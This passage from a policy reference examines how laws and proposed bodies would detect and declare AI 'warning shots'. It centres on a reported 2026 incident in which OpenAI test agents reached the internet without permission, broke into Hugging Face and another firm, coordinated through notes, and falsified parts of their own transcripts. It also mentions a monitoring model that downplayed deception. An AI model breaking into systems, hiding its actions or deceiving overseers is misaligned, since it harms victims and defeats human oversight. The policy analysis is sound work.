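Only the deception rule applies before anyone is harmed. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027, so a company could comply fully without the public learning which model was involved.

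New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the legal news site Mondaq, an earlier, broader version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested or a critical failure of the company's controls. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, and the two states' definitions of a critical safety incident now match. But New York's reporting deadline is shorter, and it starts once a company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred.

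The broadest definition is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, less than four weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It covers a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also covers stolen weights, several dangerous capabilities, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented a serious incident. The bill would stop governments and litigants from using a company's report against it, though they could still use evidence they obtained independently.

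The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Two Democrats joined Moran, a Republican, as cosponsors in August, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must harm have occurred? | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the code binds only signatories | Yes under the Act; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
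| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| H.R. 9477 | Bill | No | 7 days | Department of Commerce |

In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to inform the police or another suitable authority. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of a report involving an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

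### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria like these would catch the incidents that matter. They considered 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and arranged eight of them into a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because it was military?
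3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and was the harm at least Level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
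7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness affecting other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team worked through ten cases on paper, then varied the details to see when the result would change.

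| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese state hackers' use of Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian propaganda planted where AI models would train on it |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
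| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed; the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. Two of the five escalations, for deepfakes and psychological harm, are less well supported because neither case reached Level 4 in any single category of harm, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after assessing the combined effect of many small harms. That decision may be right, but it relied more on the assessors' judgement than on the written scale.

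The same team designed the framework, chose the cases and decided the results. A stronger test would give the cases to several independent groups and include some trivial incidents, to see how often the criteria raise a false alarm. The team also didn't apply the European and Californian laws to the ten cases, so its criticisms of those laws come from reading them.

### Why the laws miss things

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing criteria. The one most relevant to warning shots is that most criteria require confirmed harm, even when the developer can't see whether harm followed. For example, a developer might notice that its model had helped someone design a weapon but not know what the person did next.

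The evidence was similarly split in the July attack, when Hugging Face could see the damage and OpenAI had the agents' records. If the law doesn't require a report until someone has both, the report will usually be late.

SB 53's reporting rule covers stolen weights if the theft causes death or bodily injury, so a theft that caused only financial loss would not qualify unless it was catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues say that property damage also counts, but property appears only in the chapter protecting whistleblowers. Correcting this small mistake strengthens their criticism, because the law is narrower than they suggest.

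In another respect, SB 53 is wider than their account implies. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable, but they treat the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as though it applied to every report. Their example of a moderate incident that the law doesn't cover still seems right, because a data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users would probably not count as "bodily injury".

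They use that example to criticize legal thresholds that companies can't easily apply. The EU's reference to fundamental rights is too vague for an engineer to check against a log, and California's catastrophic threshold is precise but extremely high. They prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which set several moderate thresholds, such as disruption lasting more than 24 hours or affecting over 100,000 clients.

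The laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would reveal the scale of the problem. Financial firms in the EU have to combine related incidents that share a root cause. An equivalent rule for AI would have put OpenAI's early warnings from May, June and July in one file, which might have helped its leaders understand them.

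The remaining weakness concerns harms with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. If any such harm triggers escalation, escalation will be constant, but if none does, these harms will never be escalated.

One proposal is to borrow a method from banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously, and finally set the levels at which they must report them.

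The same method could help with misbehaving agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents normally try to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000 test runs, and that a report is required when the rate is more than twice that. A new model that tried in five of every 10,000 runs would trigger a report even if every attempt failed. OpenAI later found that its prototype had probed surrounding systems more as training went on, the kind of trend this method should catch.

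But a company that sets its own baseline could choose a convenient one. If it recalculated the baseline with every model, the rate could also rise substantially without ever exceeding the tolerance. Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines will probably require data from several companies.

### Five levels of lost control

Another approach is to grade how much control people have lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework with five severity levels, based on the "indications and warning" method that intelligence analysts use to detect preparations for an attack. The framework assumes that people will lose control of AI gradually, with worrying behaviour appearing first in research settings, then in ordinary use and finally across many systems.

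Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. Several warning signs may have appeared together at Level 3, but people can still correct the problem. At Level 4 they start to lose that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or working against safety measures.

Unlike a threshold based on deaths or money, this scale can identify a serious warning before a disaster. It is harder to apply when nobody has noticed the problem. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the July attack, in the sense that it controlled the computers they ran on, but it did not know they were attacking anyone.

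### The July attack under each standard

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The table counts deadlines from that date and treats every rule as if it had been in force.

| Standard | Does the attack qualify? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act definition | Arguable | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
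| California SB 53 | State officials said no; later evidence makes it arguable | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Arguable, for the same reasons as in California | 23 July |
| H.R. 9477 | Very probably | 27 July, or early June for the first escapes |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Yes, escalate | None |
| Institute for Security and Technology's levels | Level 3, with some signs of Level 4 | None |

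The attack doesn't clearly meet the EU's legal definition. Nobody died, Hugging Face recovered, and a site that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. But a regulator could argue that the theft of data and credentials seriously harmed property or breached data protection rights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, avoids most of this argument because it explicitly mentions cybersecurity breaches. A separate dispute remains over whether the Act covers models in testing.

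In California, whether the attack qualifies depends on the deception rule. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack might meet each of the rule's conditions but did not clearly meet them all. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

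Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The public now knows that some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception. The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

The incident may not meet two of the conditions. OpenAI could deny that the agents subverted its monitoring, because it says the falsification did not affect the logs its monitors use.

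The other doubt is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Cotra would presumably say it did, and Hanania would presumably disagree. California has therefore made a routine report depend on how significant the incident was. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a report is supposed to supply the information needed to answer such questions, so it makes little sense to require the answer first.

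H.R. 9477 largely avoids this problem. It would very probably have covered the attack, and perhaps also the agents that reached the internet without permission in late May. If it covered the agents, OpenAI would have had to report them to the Commerce Department in early June, about a month before the attack. The bill exempts evaluations designed to elicit unauthorised access, and OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is one. But the exemption applies only if the model is not in production use and its behaviour does not indicate how it would act there, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. OpenAI could also have disputed whether a company "knows" what only some of its staff have seen.

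The bill's definition is so broad that companies could have to report much of the routine misbehaviour that METR has documented. The Commerce Department might receive thousands of reports and overlook the important ones. The definition may suit a reporting duty, especially if companies can group minor cases together, but it would be a poor standard for publicly declaring a warning shot.

Gomez and colleagues' framework would have escalated the attack once OpenAI disclosed it, because the developer had lost control. On 16 July, when only Hugging Face had spoken publicly, the framework would probably have issued an alert, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. It issued an alert for the coding agent whose operator and model were also unidentified. The classification could therefore reasonably change within five days, so a body using these criteria should publish the date and evidence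 behind each classification.

Even if an assessor decided that OpenAI had not truly lost control, the near-miss criterion would probably still trigger an alert. Reuters reported, in an article listed by the AI Incident Database, that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, so the weakness was not confined to Hugging Face.

The attack looks like Level 3 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. But the agents had caused real harm and hidden some of their actions, both of which the institute associates with Level 4. Two careful assessors could disagree unless the scale specified which signs take priority.

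### Novel events and gaming

Any list written in advance reflects the dangers its writers thought of. California's legislators had considered a model deceiving its developer, but probably not hundreds of agents leaving one another notes. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the yearly review that the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that by August even OpenAI wanted a stronger law.

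Companies can also adapt their behaviour to a fixed rule. California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, which gives the company a reason not to search thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a company can avoid reporting by assessing less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum standard. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because it searched for them, and a badly designed rule would have rewarded it for not reading the transcripts.

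These are good reasons not to rely on a list alone. WHO's rules combine a short list of diseases that governments must always report with broader questions for judging everything else. An AI standard could likewise combine automatic triggers with a discretionary clause. H.R. 9477 partly does this by letting the commerce secretary add new kinds of incident, but only through formal rulemaking, which usually takes months. A new rule would help with the next incident of the same kind, but a declaring body would also need to be able to act on the one that had just happened.

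Novelty should probably be one of the criteria. Gomez and colleagues left it out of theirs because they thought it insufficient by itself and believed that other questions captured the relevant parts. That is reasonable for deciding whether countries need to coordinate, but a warning shot has to reveal a danger, and an event that surprises well-informed people usually reveals more about a danger than an event they expected. Arnold and Llerena also want reporting to depend partly on whether information is unexpected.

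Discretion brings back Gwern's objection that a warning shot is whatever alarms the person declaring it. It could also let a timid body ignore an embarrassing incident. Both problems would be smaller if the body could consider an event that met none of the triggers, as long as it published its reasons, but could not ignore an event that met one.

A short list of reasonable automatic triggers could include an AI system breaking into an outsider's computers without being asked, tampering with the records used to oversee it, copying its own weights without permission, or giving serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. The July attack meets the first condition and arguably the second. Sydney's threats meet none of them, and few of METR's 44 earlier cases would meet the tampering condition.

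The Chinese hackers' use of Claude Code would not trigger a review under this list, because people directed the attacks. To review it, the body would have to use its discretion or add a trigger for large-scale misuse.

When an incident meets a trigger, the body should have to publish a reasoned answer by a fixed date on whether it was a warning shot, and the answer could be no. Companies would then have less to gain from arguing over a trigger's wording, because meeting it would not automatically lead to a declaration. In July, OpenAI could leave Platformer's question about its safety policy unanswered, but a declaring body with this rule would have had to tell the public whether the attack was a warning shot.

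## What would a credible declaring body for AI need?

A body can rule by a fixed date on whether an incident was a warning shot only if somebody has noticed the incident and worked out what happened. The ruling also won't matter much if nobody has to act on it. A complete system therefore has four jobs: detecting incidents, investigating them, declaring how serious they are, and responding. In July 2026 OpenAI did much of each job for its own incident because no other body was responsible for them.

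### Who should do which job

Detection can tolerate many false reports, because each takes up only a few hours of an official's time. Victims, security firms, employees and AI companies may all notice something odd, and they need one office to report it to. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company didn't notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

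Investigators should be separate from regulators, as in American aviation, because engineers will probably say more to someone who can't fine their employer or suspend its products.

The official who declares a warning shot shouldn't control the response either. In 2019, one of WHO's concerns about declaring an Ebola emergency was the damage to Congo's economy. An official whose declaration automatically shut down a company's main product would be under much more pressure to wait.

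Investigating and declaring may not need separate organisations. The investigators know the evidence best, and there are few of them. But if they also make the declaration, readers who reject their view of the future may also reject their facts. Cotra partly avoided this by publishing a personal verdict separately from the joint report. Similarly, investigators in a single organisation could sign the factual findings while one named official, advised by a panel, decides the grade.

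### What investigators would need

Each power in the table addresses a failure that has occurred, or nearly occurred, in an AI incident or a comparable field.

| Power | Failure it would help to prevent |
|---|---|
| Order companies to preserve logs and models | Routine deletion destroys evidence before anyone looks for it |
| Compel access to records | The company chooses which dates outsiders can examine, as OpenAI did |
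| Run the models involved | Nobody can check whether the behaviour recurs, as with OpenAI's deactivated prototype |
| Interview staff and protect them | Employees stay quiet because they fear dismissal |
| Use analysis tools independent of the suspect model | The analysis plays down deception, as GPT-5.6 Sol's sometimes did |
| Publish without a company veto | The company decides what the public learns |
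| Rely on secure funding | A government or donor ends an inquiry by withdrawing the money |
| Publish dissents | A divided panel looks unanimous, and critics can't see what it disagreed about |

Preservation is the most urgent power, because the others are useless once the evidence is gone. A company's duty to preserve evidence should begin as soon as it suspects a serious incident. The duty should cover the transcripts, the agents' instructions, the model's weights, and versions of the model saved during training, which could show when the behaviour appeared. Storing the weights is cheap, though protecting them from theft would cost far more. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

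Investigators could run the model on the company's own computers, cut off from the internet, as long as they chose the instructions and the company couldn't see the results before publication. They could then repeat the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's account of its worst incident. If a company objected that a prototype was too dangerous to run even in isolation, it should have to explain why in writing. The explanation would be relevant to how serious the incident was.

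Investigators could have a downloadable model read the transcripts on their own computers, as Hugging Face did in July. This would keep the confidential material from rival companies. They would still need to know how often the model missed deception. If they hid 50 transcripts with known deception among the real ones and the model found 45, it would have missed 10%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. A finding that "very few" agents had lied would be more informative if reported with that miss rate.

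A company should be able to ask investigators to leave out trade secrets, but somebody else should decide, and the report should list what was left out and why. Employees who are interviewed also need legal protection. After OpenAI dismissed two people who had worked on its Hugging Face investigation, an employee might reasonably want a legal guarantee against dismissal before describing what on-call staff saw on 27 June.

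### The proposals on the table

Several proposals would create some of these powers. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency, and quoted the argument that "luck is no substitute for the law". On 24 September, Democratic Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would add | Main weakness |
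|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Five members confirmed by the Senate | Subpoenas, and reviews of near misses | Focuses on hacks of federal systems and critical infrastructure |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Reports within 72 hours, even without harm, and a power to suspend models | No subpoenas |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Preserved model weights and activity records, and graduated emergency orders | Excludes incidents in structured tests from reporting |
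| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | A new risk board and the National Security Agency | Access to models 21 days before release | Incident reporting is voluntary |
| Ortega's incident regime | A government agency | Reports within 24 hours, access to models and compulsory fixes | Covers only publicly deployed systems |

Markey's bill comes closest to an NTSB for AI. As Johnson describes it, the board would investigate without assigning legal fault, and no more than three of its five members could belong to one party. But the bill might not clearly cover the July attack, because Hugging Face isn't a federal system and probably isn't critical infrastructure. The board could perhaps investigate the attack under its separate authority to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain, since many developers get models from Hugging Face. A broader remit would avoid disputes over jurisdiction and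 also cover dangers unrelated to hacking.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) is better at detection. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of an advanced model, even if no one is hurt. On a natural reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The official who received the report would have had no power to subpoena evidence to check it.

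The same bill contains the closest thing to a formal declaration in any of these proposals. The commerce secretary could suspend a model, including one used only inside a company, after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for casualties and damage matches the one in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It is sensible for shutting a model down but too high for announcing a warning shot, which may do very little damage. The secretary would also control the response as well as make the finding.

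The AI Kill Switch Act mostly concerns the response. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), officials could order a company to slow a model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day. The bill also includes a duty to preserve weights and activity records, which is the provision an investigator would most want to adopt.

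U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the National Security Agency access to a model's weights before release. That would not have helped with the prototype behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The bill would also create a federal database that gives each incident a single identifier, which would at least keep one attack from appearing as seven entries.

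*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident. Suppose OpenAI had written such a case for its security tests, including the claim that agents could not reach the internet. The agents that did so in late May would have disproved the claim, and the event would have counted as an incident whether or not it caused harm.

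This partly answers Gwern's complaint that sceptics never say in advance what would change their minds, because the company would have to do so. But the company could write claims too vague for any evidence to weaken, so an outsider would have to approve the wording. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems but notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for internal use, which looks like the more urgent of the two after July.

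The bipartisan bill of November 2026 would put cyber and AI reviews under one board. DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Combining cyber and AI reviews makes sense early in an investigation, when nobody may know whether an AI system was responsible. The board would still need people who understand how training shapes a model, because specialists in break-ins mostly study how an intruder got in.

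Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, as under deliberation. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th)* (2026) shows that the Kill Switch Act went to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and its *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) shows that Warner's bill went to the Senate commerce committee. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

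Their prospects after that are hard to judge. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) notes that Democrats take over the majority in January. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks on a Senate safety bill between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. The House also has a new AI safety caucus, and seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The caucus wants to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after an incident to brief lawmakers, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Such briefings could spread information faster, but a caucus can't compel anyone to provide it.

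### Should several bodies have to agree?

A declaration by an American board might not convince the Chinese government, and one by a European board might not convince the US government. One solution is an international panel. Another is to let several national bodies judge the same incident separately and announce a joint finding only when enough of them agree.

The number of bodies required makes a large difference. The invented statutory investigator from the start of this reference declares 90% of real events and 5% of false rumours. The table shows the results for more than one such body, given 1,000 rumours of which 100 are true, and assuming that the bodies' mistakes are independent.

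| Rule for a declaration | Real events declared, out of 100 | False rumours declared, out of 900 | Chance that a declaration is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Either of two bodies | 99 | 88 | 53% |
| Both of two bodies | 81 | 2 | 97% |
| Any two of three bodies | 97 | 7 | 94% |

If there are two bodies and both must agree, their declarations are very reliable, but they miss almost a fifth of real events. Either government can also veto a finding, even one about its own industry. Requiring two of three bodies to agree is nearly as reliable, misses far fewer events, and gives no single country a veto.

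These figures are too optimistic if all three bodies read the same transcripts from the same company, because one missing file could lead them all to the same error. To gain much from the rule, they would need some separate evidence, such as victims' logs, and separate teams to analyse what they shared. The calculation also applies only to findings of fact. Agreement among three countries on an incident's significance would make the judgement more legitimate, but it wouldn't prove it correct.

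Several authorities judged the severity of the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011. The country where a nuclear accident happens grades it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from one to seven. Japan first graded Fukushima four, then five, and raised it to seven in April. France's nuclear safety authority had publicly put it at six within days of the accident. Japan had reasons to be cautious with incomplete data, but the French authority, which had less at stake, gave an early grade closer to the final one.

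### Objections

AI companies might capture the body that is supposed to judge them. Warner's risk board would include experts who work for AI developers. They would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". The board would set evaluation methods, not judge incidents. If a declaring body adopted the same rule, an employee of one company might be allowed to vote on a rival's accident, because the benefit would be indirect.

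The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and would license outside verifiers only if they showed they were independent of the AI industry. This is safer, but it could exclude competent people. METR, for example, takes free model credits from AI companies and might have to change how it works to qualify. Aviation's compromise seems best. A developer's engineers could help establish the facts, including facts about rivals, but would have no part in the analysis or the vote.

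Political control is harder to prevent. Markey's five-year terms and party limits would help, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, so fixed terms now protect members less than they appear to. A president can also leave seats empty, so staff should have to publish by the deadline even if the body has no members. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, and the under secretary would have no dedicated funding. A compulsory levy on large AI developers would be more secure if it went straight to the body and no company could reduce its share after an unwelcome finding.

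A declaring body would be limited by a shortage of experts, which no statute can fix. In July, three specialists relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and AI companies can pay such specialists more than a government can. A small permanent staff could manage the evidence and call in researchers from universities and evaluators for serious incidents, much as WHO assembles a committee for each outbreak. If several incidents occurred in the same month, as they did in July, the body would have to choose which to examine fully and explain why.

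Companies also worry about exposing secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. This worry is reasonable because stolen weights could do more damage than the incident under investigation. Keeping the model on the company's premises removes much of the risk. Warner's bill would go further and allow closed sessions whenever the commerce secretary decided that they involved "proprietary business information". That rule would be much too broad for a body that judges incidents, since nearly all the evidence about how a model behaves belongs to the company that built it.

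A legal duty to report might make companies less open. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub and asked whether a company that found a dangerous capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem. A voluntary hub is useful for minor cases that no law could list. For serious cases, events since then support a duty to report. Anthropic's report on its own break-ins is evidence in favour of voluntary disclosure, but OpenAI published its account of the 5 July takeover only after a larger incident had drawn attention to it. The law can reduce the incentive to hide incidents by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

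*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that while House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, Republicans complained that the federal government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had. The Republicans have a point, because a reporting duty that nobody enforces would achieve little. But the existing hacking law doesn't make anyone responsible for saying what an incident implies about the next model.

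The faster a declaring body tries to act, the more false alarms it will tend to raise. It can ease this tradeoff by publishing in stages, starting with a provisional statement that it expects to revise. It should also publish every earlier grade next to the current one, so people can see how often it has been wrong and in which direction.

### Does a declaration change anything by itself?

Nuclear accidents suggest that a severity rating alone doesn't determine how governments respond. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the highest rating on the international scale. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. After Fukushima, they agreed on a non-binding action plan. One reason for the difference is that the conventions already existed by 2011.

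Several other conditions favoured agreement in 1986. Fallout had crossed borders, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected it two days after the Chernobyl explosion, before the Soviet Union admitted anything. No treaty had obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours, so the gap in the law was obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had experts and lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War would work with. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should hold the meeting.

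The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced no treaty. Its effects were mostly domestic, and the United States could fix its own rules. But American nuclear companies set up an institute that year to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association. A small warning can therefore be useful even if governments do little at the time, provided somebody builds something the next response can use.

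AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and its strongest developers are in rival countries, so a declaration in July would probably not have led to a treaty. It might still have been useful, because even OpenAI's own announcement was. Two days after that announcement, Anthropic started the search that uncovered its own break-ins.

The response to a serious grade should be agreed beforehand. When the body issues one, every large developer should have to search its records for similar behaviour within a fixed time and report how it searched, even if it finds nothing. The company involved should pause the type of test that went wrong until it has explained its new safeguards. The government should have to reply publicly to the body's recommendations, as the US transportation secretary already must within 90 days of receiving one from the NTSB.

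None of these duties is severe enough to make an official afraid of declaring. A regulator could still suspend a model, but only after making its own finding under its own standard.

### The Hugging Face incident replayed

Suppose that such a body had existed in the summer of 2026, with subpoena powers and a deadline for each stage. Suppose also that it used three grades:

- Notice: a safeguard failed, but the problem appears to be confined to one company.
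- Warning: the incident exposed a weakness that other developers probably share.
- Grave warning: an AI system's behaviour could plausibly lead to mass harm with a more capable system or a more critical target, and nobody has shown that existing safeguards would prevent it.

The highest grade is a declared warning shot. The clock starts when Hugging Face reports the break-in.

| Day | Date | What the body does |
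|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 July 2026 | Sends technical traces from Hugging Face's logs to AI companies and tells them to check their own agents |
| 4 | 20 July | Receives OpenAI's report of a match and orders it to preserve its records and both models |
| 7 | 23 July | Publishes a provisional statement |
| 45 | 30 August | Publishes a graded declaration with any dissents |
| 180 | 12 January 2027 | Publishes its final report |

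The notice on day 0 might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents a day or two sooner. It would not have protected Hugging Face, which had shut out the last of them on 13 July.

An earlier report could have done more. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July takeover of its internal service within 72 hours, the body would have received the report by 8 July. Tests had restarted on 7 July, and the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so officials would have had only three days to understand the report and ask for a pause. A report on the agents that reached the internet in late May would have given them about five weeks. Somebody at OpenAI would also have had to write that report and get it approved, and the company's leaders might have learned about the message board in the process.

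On day 7 the body could have confirmed that the break-in occurred and that OpenAI's models were responsible, because the two companies' records matched. It would have listed the cause as unknown. It would also have issued a provisional warning, because agents had broken into an outsider's computers without being asked. It would not yet have known that hundreds of agents took part, and if it had repeated OpenAI's description of the prototype as "pre-release", it would have had to correct this on 28 July.

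By day 45 the investigators would have had at least the evidence that METR and Redwood had, and staff records from May and June. They would have known about the 700 or so agents that joined the attack and about the falsified transcripts. They could also have compared the attack with the breach in Australia, if OpenAI had reported that breach promptly after discovering it in August. This evidence would probably have justified raising the grade to a grave warning for research agents running without production safeguards. For ordinary chatbots, the body might have stayed at a notice, given OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards on those chatbots sharply reduced such attacks. A panel member who shared Hanania's view of the incident could have published a dissent, and readers would have seen that the disagreement was about future risk, not about who broke into Hugging Face.

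Investigators would have spent most of the remaining four and a half months on the cause. They could have rerun the prototype in isolation, with and without the safeguards, and examined saved versions to find when it began probing other systems. They could also have checked Shlegeris's guess that OpenAI gave some of the models no alignment training. If he was right, the incident would be a weaker warning, and the body might have to lower the incident's grade in January, in a document as prominent as the one that raised it.
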